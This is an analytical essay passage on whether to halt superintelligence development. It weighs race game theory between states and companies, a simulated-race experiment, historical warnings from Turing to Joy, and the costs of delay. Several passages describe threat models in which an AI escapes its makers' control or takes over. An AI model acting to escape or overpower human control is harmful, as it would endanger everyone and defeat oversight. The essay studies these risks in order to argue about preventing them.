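A few AI researchers may also be harder to replace than the companies that employ them. Drago mentions reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and raised the offer by about half after he refused. Companies don't offer that much to people they could easily replace. If a large share of the leading researchers refused to work on superintelligence, they would probably delay it. But their influence will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

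Even when it is true that someone else would do the work anyway, that justifies less than people often suppose. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it more eagerly. Anyone who judges only by results should tell him to accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons. On this view, a researcher can have good reason to refuse even if refusing changes nothing.

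Even someone who cares only about results has to compare them honestly. If a rival would finish the same system a year later, the builder is responsible for its arriving a year earlier. Waiting that year might allow time for safety research or for preparing laws, but it might also do harm if the system would have cured diseases in the meantime.

Matthew Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize say that automation is inevitable but that people should hasten it, because it could bring medical cures and great wealth. They can claim credit for the cures only if their work makes automation arrive sooner, and in that case they are also responsible for harms caused by its early arrival. In a passage that Drago quotes, Barnett has estimated a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. He thinks people could live on investments and public support instead. That may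 be right, but governments would need time to arrange it, which is a reason to care when automation arrives.

Another version of the excuse is that a responsible developer should build AI before a careless one does. This argument is stronger because it compares two different outcomes, but it holds only if the responsible developer actually behaves better under pressure and its presence doesn't make everyone else hurry. The American bomb project began with similar reasoning about Germany, which turned out not to be close to having a bomb.

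The excuse that advanced AI is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society, point out that technological determinism has "real consequences" when powerful people accept it, even if it is false. Suppose five companies would each prefer that nobody build a superintelligence, but each expects the other four to try. All five will build one, and each can correctly say that its own refusal would have made little difference, even though they could have stopped together.

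A company in that position has a reason to keep working, but also a reason to want a rule that would bind its competitors. It could say publicly what it would give up if they did the same, and accept the inspections needed to prove it had done so. If it lobbies against such a rule instead, it helps create the situation it uses as an excuse.

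## Is racing to superintelligence in each rival's interest?

If each company would stop as long as the others did, they need only be sure that the others will stop. If each would rather carry on alone while the others stopped, they need a rule with penalties. The same is true of countries, and most of the argument about racing concerns the United States and China. If each country would gain by stopping once it knew the other had stopped, self-interest would be enough reason to stop, without anyone having to win a moral argument first.

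### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Here, defecting means racing and cooperating means holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a table for each game, with country A's payoff first in each cell and country B's second.

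| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An outcome is stable if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so the only stable outcome is a race in which each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. In the trust dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is a mutual race, because neither side wants to be the only one holding back.

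Two countries in the prisoner's dilemma could make restraint stable by imposing a penalty of more than 1 on whoever races, whereas in the trust dilemma they need only enough confidence in each other. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman with the first formal model of a race to superintelligence, published in 2016. In that model, competing teams skimp on safety to get ahead, and knowing more about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely. The model treats a disaster as no worse for a team than complete defeat by an enemy. Much of the later disagreement is about what rivals should do if a disaster would be worse than defeat.

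### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the usual reasons for racing but argue that they are also reasons not to race. Advocates of an American race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are informed enough to know this. If so, China's government knows it too. An American system that could disable China's nuclear forces would threaten China's survival, so China would have a reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished, and might consider a limited attack on data centres less dangerous than waiting.

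Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide how close it was, but its data centres would be too large to hide easily. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time for safety. Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the American system, the United States gains little from its lead, and if it can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

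They add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. The first is that the makers could lose control. To overpower every other army and AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast, which is when it would be hardest to control, and it would also be able to defeat the army of the country that built it. The second is that, if the makers did keep control, a handful of people could use it to dominate their own country, which might end American democracy even if the United States won the race.

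This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions. It doesn't apply to people who expect AI to bring only a gradual military advantage, but they also have less reason to race. The danger to democracy is a less persuasive appeal to self-interest, because the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to be in control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs one at a time until it becomes the trust dilemma. They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. This doesn't change anyone's best choice, because a country will still join a race it fears if being the only one to hold back seems worse.

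Next they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A country whose AI had reached level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29, and the country behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone is then worth as much as mutual restraint. Finally they raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could share safety research and would be less likely to fight. That last change produces the trust dilemma. But cooperation is worth 5 only if it works, and they don't estimate how likely that is.

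They also take no position on whether to race against a country that is certain to race. They think no country is certain to race, and that racing could provoke a rival into joining when it would otherwise have held back. In July 2025 they argued that a race to AGI hadn't really begun, since governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models. Companies have invested far more since then, but that isn't the same as governments setting out to win at any cost.

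States could also use threats to stop their rivals. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by being ready to sabotage any project that came close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they worry that if developers learned to defend themselves against cyberattacks, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence. More efficient training would also eventually remove the need for the large data centres that make good targets.

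### The case for keeping ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, because an authoritarian government that built superintelligence first might dominate other countries permanently. He thought a treaty would be very unstable, because once AI systems could do AI research, a country that broke the agreement might gain a decisive lead within months. A government that took the danger seriously enough to sign would also understand how much it could gain by cheating.

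*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who disagrees with Aschenbrenner, also quotes the writer Hunter Ash on how superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it knows that using them would bring retaliation. People who fear superintelligence think building it and using it are the same act. If a rival secretly built superintelligence and kept control of it, a country that had kept its promise not to would have nothing to retaliate with.

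Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a government concerned only with survival would build a superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that losing control might end humanity. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries 20%, so the United States builds. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building to less than 10%.

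People who favour racing also say that safety researchers may learn more from the most capable systems, and that a country with a lead of several months could use that time for testing. But a government afraid of losing may never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

The 2026 essay answers Ash by working out how likely a disaster must be before a country would rather nobody built a superintelligence than build one alone. Suppose that winning is worth $G$ more than nobody building one, that losing control is worth $H$ less, and that the chance of losing control is $q$. Building alone is worth $(1-q)G - qH$, which is negative when

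$$q > \frac{G}{G+H}$$

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the chance of losing control has to be more than 50% to deter racing. If it is nine times as bad, anything over 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, anything over 1% is enough. Ash had said that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%, but by the formula, this is true only for someone who thinks extinction is no worse than victory is good. The formula also assumes that the rival really has stopped, so it leaves out the harm of losing to a rival, which was what worried Ash.

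### How much trust would it take?

The harm of losing matters when a country can't be sure what its rival is doing. Let $t$ be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. In the trust dilemma above, A expects $5t$ from holding back and $3t + (1-t)$ from racing. Holding back is better when

$$5t > 3t + (1-t), \quad \text{or} \quad t > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Katzke and Futerman assume more optimistic payoffs: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will too is greater than one in nine. They conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

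That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. In their example, this is hardly worse than a mutual race, whereas Aschenbrenner and Ash think it is much worse. If holding back alone were worth −20 instead, A would need to be at least 72% sure that B would hold back too. A government could therefore agree that it is in a trust dilemma and still race, because it doesn't trust its rival enough.

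Better inspections would help, though the limits that made them hard to agree on for earlier weapons would still apply. Making defeat less terrible would also help. If each country could credibly promise to share the benefits and leave the other alone if it won, both could accept more doubt about whether the other was cheating. But such a promise would be hard to believe, because a country with a superintelligence could break it without fear.

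### When the danger outweighs the prize

Several researchers have tried to work out how dangerous a race must be before restraint becomes stable. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, imagine two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting safety. One of them is certain to build it. The first to do so gains $V_1$ and the other gains $V_2$. If only one speeds up, the careful country's chance of being first falls from 0.5 to $x$. If either speeds up, both suffer an expected loss of $D$. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

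$$(0.5 - x)(V_1 - V_2) > D$$

The left side is what a country gains by speeding up alone. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and $x$ is 0.3. Speeding up alone then adds 1.6. If the expected loss is 1, each country speeds up whatever the other does. If the expected loss is 3, they are in a trust dilemma, and mutual restraint is stable.

In this model, though, a country never holds back while its rival is speeding up, however large the loss. The model assumes that both countries suffer the full loss as soon as one of them speeds up, so the other has nothing more to lose by joining in. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because two reckless projects are likely to be more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing it would change the game.

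They also consider a race that takes place over many rounds. Let $p$ be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Until it arrives, each country earns $r$ per round if both are careful, and a country that speeds up alone earns $r'$. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(V_1-V_2) - D\big] < r - r'$$

With the same illustrative numbers and a loss of 1, the expression in square brackets is 0.6. Careful development then has to be worth only about 0.07 more per round than speeding up if there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next round, but 0.6 more if that chance is 50%. Countries should therefore find it easier to cooperate while AGI still seems far away.

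But careful development has to pay better in the meantime, and at present AI companies usually earn more by releasing a better model sooner. Two countries could also threaten to race permanently if either was caught cheating. This could keep both careful even if cheating would bring a short-term gain, but only if they value the future enough and can detect cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, considers risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

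### Putting a number on the danger

In the model that Roussel and colleagues built, holding back can pay even against a rival that races, because the danger depends on how the winner behaved. Two states each choose to race or to pause. The model has these quantities:

- $P$ is a state's base chance of winning, when both make the same choice. It is 0.5 if they are level.
- $W$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth $1-W$.
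- $C$ is the cost of lost control, measured on the same scale. Both states suffer it, whoever wins.
- $s$ is the chance that a state that raced and won stays safe. A state that paused always stays safe.
- $\sigma$ is uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a state's advantages decide who wins.
- $B = (1-s)/\sigma$ measures how much racing improves a state's chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues set $s$ at 0.85, so a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They base this on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. That makes 15% a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the real risk.

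Pausing is a state's best reply to a rival that pauses if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P) - 1$$

and its best reply to a rival that races if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P) - 1$$

Both thresholds rise with the winner's advantage, because a state gains more by racing. They fall as $P$ rises, because a state that will probably win anyway gains less by racing.

Take two equal states and a winner that gains everything, so $P = 0.5$ and $W = 1$. With $s = 0.85$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, $B$ is 0.75, and the thresholds are

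$$\frac{1}{0.15}\,(1-e^{-0.75})(0.5) - 1 \approx 0.76$$

$$\frac{0.85}{0.15}\,(e^{0.75}-1)(0.5) - 1 \approx 2.16$$

When the winner gains everything, losing safely is worth 0. A cost of 1 therefore means that losing control is as much worse than defeat as victory is better than defeat. The payoffs at three different costs show how a state's best choice changes:

| Cost of lost control | Pause, rival pauses | Race, rival pauses | Pause, rival races | Race, rival races |
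|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.18 |

If the cost is below 0.76, each state is better off racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.76 and 2.16, each state does best by copying the other, which is a trust dilemma. Above 2.16, each should pause whatever the other does. A state that pauses while its rival races may still fare badly, but racing too would be worse, because a reckless winner could then come from either state.

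With $\sigma = 0.1$ the thresholds rise to about 1.59 and 8.86. A state that races against a paused rival now wins 82% of the time, up from 68%, so it has more reason to race. The range in which the outcome depends on trust becomes about five times as wide. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one of the two states always wins, so $\sigma$ measures how much luck decides which one. They describe it instead as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

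Governments could also lower the thresholds by reducing what the winner gains at the loser's expense. With $\sigma$ still at 0.1, cutting $W$ from 1 to 0.7 brings them down to about 0.81 and 5.91.

A reader who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone will probably put the cost well above 2, since few people think victory over a rival is as good as extinction is bad. Someone who thinks living under a foreign dictatorship is hardly better than dying will put it close to 0. Much of the dispute about racing depends on how people compare these outcomes, which game theory can't settle.

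### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues name four strategic worlds. Two equal states can be in any of three of them, depending on how harmful a loss of control would be. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

The fourth world, Subversion, can arise only if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader's base chance of winning is 80%, with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. The leader will pause regardless of what its rival does once the cost passes about 0.27. The trailing state won't pause until the cost reaches about 1.81, because racing against a paused leader can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 35%. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the trailing state races.

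This may be the most relevant of the four, since the United States has much more computing power than China. A lead makes it easier for the United States to pause but gives China more reason to take risks. For both to stop, China would have to fear a loss of control more than the United States did, or expect less harm from coming second.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important limitation is that if both states "pause", one of them still wins the race, but safely. Pausing here therefore means developing carefully, and the model assumes that enough care would remove the danger completely. It shows that two self-interested states could agree to slow down, but not that they would agree to leave superintelligence unbuilt. The 2026 essay comes closer to testing a real ban, because in its model nothing happens if neither side builds.

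The model also assumes that speed and danger rise together. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the thresholds for equal states are about 1.21 and 1.70. The lower risk does not make racing much more attractive, because the state also gains less speed. If a state could move much faster at only slightly greater risk, both thresholds would be higher.

Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. Each state chooses only once, whereas real governments could watch each other and respond. They model only two states, and expect that more competitors would leave less room for a pause. Each state acts as one person, although an American president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interests. Each state also has only two options. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller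 (2026) suggest a third, which is to make the country more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Both states in the model also agree on how bad a loss of control would be. Suppose instead that one puts the harm at 4 and the other at 0.5, in the case with equal states and $\sigma = 0.2$. The worried state pauses, while the other races and wins about 68% of the time. A government that fears superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to share its evidence of the danger with its rival. But sharing evidence of its own progress could do harm if the 2016 model is right, and inspectors might find it hard to reveal one kind of evidence without the other.

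Two of the seven people who wrote the paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check the algebra, so this affiliation matters mainly for judging the values they chose and their conclusion that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. That conclusion rests on evidence that people are becoming more worried, which is separate from whether the model is right.

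### How people behave in a simulated race

All these models assume the players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how real people play. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them one and a half and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

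Each unsafe move increased a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the race. Only a player who won or tied could have a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who made only unsafe moves faced the maximum risk, and one who made unsafe moves half the time faced half of it.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but this didn't happen. The researchers also expected people's general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't do so significantly. They added the 10% version later to test a prediction that the differences would be larger at low risk.

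The rules may partly explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, one unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. Even in the most dangerous version, that move carried only a 10% risk of a setback. A player could therefore take a small risk for a large prize, provided the other player didn't respond.

The other findings came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers planned only after their original predictions had failed. They examined 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were more than 80% higher in that case. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

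The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move fell by about a quarter with each step of lead, which implies that players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in another ($p = 0.113$). The pattern also seemed to disappear or reverse among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival. Because each choice depended on everything earlier in the race, the analysis can't show that a rival's move caused the response.

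Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. When selection was fairly strong, players who always made unsafe moves did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to begin with an unsafe move and then copy the rival. At 90%, it was to begin with a safe move and then copy the rival. These results somewhat support the idea that greater danger can make restraint worthwhile, though real participants responded to danger much less clearly.

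People playing a short game for small sums are a poor guide to how governments would behave, but it is plausible that governments would copy each other too. If they do, one country's visible shortcuts would encourage shortcuts elsewhere, and visible care might discourage them.

The biggest difference from a race to superintelligence is that each player's risk fell only on that player. A participant who always played safe might lose the prize but could never be hurt by the other player's setback. A country that held back from building superintelligence could still be harmed if its rival lost control. Shared danger might make people more careful, since their choices would affect someone else. It might also lead them to think, like the countries in the RAND model, that they had nothing more to lose once the other side was racing.

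## Is superintelligence a different kind of reason to stop?

Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* describes a country that destroyed most of its machines because a scholar had persuaded people that machines would otherwise evolve and come to rule them. The computing pioneer Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 lecture. Assuming for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines, he reasoned that the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and would not die, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he said that people should feel "greatly humbled" even if they could keep the machines subservient by switching them off at the right moments.

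Turing did not suggest that anybody should stop. He expected opposition mainly from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines meant. Historians disagree about how much of this he meant as a joke.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had a more practical worry, that people might not understand why a machine had acted as it did until it was too late to intervene. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that a program that learned to play checkers could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He argued that people should therefore check beforehand that the goal they gave a machine was what they wanted, and not just something that resembled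 it. A machine trained on war games, for example, might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with what machines could do, but he didn't call for a ban.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant roughly what people now call superintelligent. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological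 Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that the machine would probably arrive before 2000.

Good later changed his mind. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note that Good wrote for a 1998 award ceremony. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would keep them from preventing a machine takeover.

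Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted some work to stop. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed when people confided in it. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man* summarizes his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, as arguing that computers ought not to do certain things and that scientists ought not to do certain research. Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a calculation that people can program, from choosing, which takes judgment. According to SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but thought people should never let it make important decisions, because it would lack compassion and wisdom.

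Weizenbaum also gave two tests for research that scientists should reject, both quoted by the education technologist Stephen Downes. One was whether the idea ought to disgust any civilised person, as he thought connecting an animal's brain to a computer should. The other was whether the work would have "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and his example was speech recognition. This second test would rule out nearly every important invention. Speech recognition is now standard on smartphones, and some people who can't type depend on it. Weizenbaum reasonably feared that governments would use it to monitor telephone calls, but his test takes no account of how bad the side effects might be or what good the invention might do.

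In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made a broader appeal in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots, especially because they might be able to copy themselves. Verfassungsblog quotes his conclusion that, since no defence would work, the only realistic choice was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". The essay started a long public debate, but research in all three fields continued.

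This history is weak evidence that people will ignore any warning about AI, because Turing and Wiener didn't ask anybody to stop, and Good at first argued for going ahead. Nobody then knew how to build the machine, so a researcher could agree that it would be dangerous and keep working.

### Danger to the builder

A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its makers and their families along with everyone else, whereas a mill owner in 1812 didn't risk losing his own living to a shearing machine and Robert Edwards was in no danger from in vitro fertilisation. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the competition to build a superintelligence a "suicide race" and argues that world leaders could stop it if they came to see how little anyone understands these machines. On this view, a selfish developer has much the same reason to stop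 as a conscientious one. AI Impacts would not count stopping out of self-interest as resisting a temptation, but the machine would still go unbuilt. The same shared danger can make restraint stable in the formal models of a race.

The atomic bomb project provides a precedent. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. His colleagues calculated whether this could happen and concluded that such a reaction would lose heat too fast to spread. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the odds of destroying the Earth had been worse than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, insisted that burning up the atmosphere was physically impossible.

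The people who dismissed moral objections to the bomb did stop to check a danger that threatened them too. By Compton's standard, nobody should be building superintelligence, since many of the AI researchers in the surveys that Roussel and colleagues used put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, over 30,000 times his limit. But the bomb's designers could calculate their risk with equations they agreed on, while developers of superintelligence have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously.

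Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026). A builder who shares that view has no selfish reason to stop. Others think the risk is real but that they can avoid it. The danger to builders therefore restrains only those who believe they face it.

This is a bigger problem when there are several builders, because the most optimistic one may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose that superintelligence really is too dangerous to build, and that each of five companies has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

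$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Companies that read the same research would tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower the figure. Any rule that let the cautious companies stop the rest would also lower it. But a project can still be likely to go ahead when each participant would probably reject it.

### What a delay would cost

If a mistake with superintelligence were irreversible, it would make sense to wait until the chance of a mistake was very low. With most of the technologies in the earlier cases, people could change their minds. Germany could close its reactors, and biologists could tighten or relax the rules on gene splicing as they learned more. But people who lost control of a superintelligence might have no way to undo the mistake.

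The best objection is that delay also does irreversible harm, because people may die of diseases that AI could have helped cure while others wait for better safety research. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also be able to design a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine that also worked against natural viruses. A ban on such systems would prevent them from designing either the virus or the vaccine.

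Some rough arithmetic shows what this objection implies. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 30 million lives. Losing control might kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of that by more than

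$$\frac{30 \text{ million}}{8 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.4\%$$

This means a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.6%. A ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by almost 4 points. People who also count future generations, or who expect specialised AI to find many of the cures anyway, would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction. But if nobody makes the technology safer during the delay, more people die for no benefit. The objection is therefore strong against waiting for its own sake, but much weaker if researchers use the time to work on a danger they have some hope of reducing.

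### Jet engines in 1920

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. LeCun replied that banning superintelligence now would be like banning jet engines in 1920.

LeCun had been using versions of this comparison for years. At a Paris press event covered by Fortune (2023), he likened worries about AI to asking in 1930 how anyone would make a turbojet safe. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it. Airliners became very safe through decades of engineering, most of which an outsider could not have followed or predicted.

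This argument has some merit, because it is hard to regulate a technology before it exists. No aircraft flew on a jet engine until 1939, so a legislator in 1920 would not have known what to regulate. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure thousands of times, and found that metal fatigue had cracked it. Nobody could have written a useful rule about that before jets existed, and a ban would have prevented all the later, safer ones.

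But engineers could learn from the Comet crashes because they killed only the people on board. The analogy assumes that the first failures of superintelligence would be similarly limited, and Miotti and LeCun disagree about that. LeCun expects limited failures because he thinks AI improves gradually. At a press conference in Seoul in October, he said that AI develops step by step in many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He added that, with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

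At the same event, LeCun said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. Those exceptions are large because AI research is largely mathematics and software. If AI systems can increasingly do that research, progress may not stay gradual, as Good argued in 1965. Good also thought that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost, which would leave little time between the two.

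The date in the analogy is also doubtful. In 1920 hardly anyone was trying to build a jet engine, whereas several of the world's richest companies are now trying to build superintelligence. Banning superintelligence in 2026 looks more like banning jets in the late 1930s, when engineers already had working prototypes and governments wanted them for war. Such a ban would be better informed but harder to impose.

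In Paris LeCun also said that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He concedes that people can decide not to build something, but he assumes that the developers will recognise the danger in time and that none of their rivals will disagree.

### No obvious place to stop

Gradual progress makes AI easier to study but may make it harder to give up. Janet Mertz had a particular experiment to cancel, and a doctor trying to clone a baby has to transfer an embryo on a particular day. Such acts give objectors something definite to forbid. An AI company trains one model after another, each somewhat better than the last, and may never reach a point where it must decide whether to build a superintelligence.

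Small steps can also add up to a large risk. If each new model carried a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, 20 models would together carry about an 18% chance. A company might accept each step even though it would have refused the whole series.

People also get used to each step. When a computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, many saw it as a humiliation for humanity, but today people play chess as much as ever. The speech recognition that Weizenbaum thought nobody should develop now seems trivial. It is often reasonable to be less alarmed by a system once millions of people have used it safely, but their experience is a poor guide to the safety of a far more capable one.

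### Losing first place

Even a superintelligence that killed nobody would end humanity's position as the most capable species. Turing compared this to the prospect of being superseded by the pig or the rat, and thought people should find it both dangerous and humiliating. Wiener thought superintelligence would also undermine human control. He argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. As an example, he said that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his duller Roman master.

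One could easily dismiss this as vanity. People don't mind that a crane is stronger than they are, and most already depend on companies and governments far more capable than any individual. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, rejects this whole way of thinking. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term that does harm when it dominates public debate. He prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon.

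Losing power is different from losing pride, though. Kasparov lost a match but kept his vote, his income and his ability to refuse what others wanted. If machines did most of the work and made most of the important decisions, people might lose all three, even if the machines treated them well. That concern doesn't depend on extinction or on how "superintelligence" is defined. But the loss would also be gradual, because a manager who leaves one more decision to a machine will usually have a good reason for doing so.

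### Might the machine itself matter?

Unlike earlier weapons and factory machines, a superintelligence might itself be wronged. Maas notes in his Verfassungsblog essay that AI systems could have moral standing under some ethical theories. If a superintelligence could suffer, its makers might wrong it by forcing it to work or deleting it. Copying would make this worse, since a developer could repeat the same wrong millions of times.

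The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether a machine can have experiences, and computing power alone may have no bearing on whether it can. The argument can also support building such machines, because if they could live very good lives, not building them would forgo something valuable.

The closest precedents are embryo research and in vitro fertilisation, where critics also said that scientists might wrong the very thing they created. That objection led to limits, such as Britain's fourteen-day rule, but it didn't stop the work. It would probably win less protection for machines, at least at first, because the Catholic Church speaks up for embryos, while the companies that know most about AI systems would lose money if the public decided that those systems had rights.

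### Leave it unbuilt or build it carefully?

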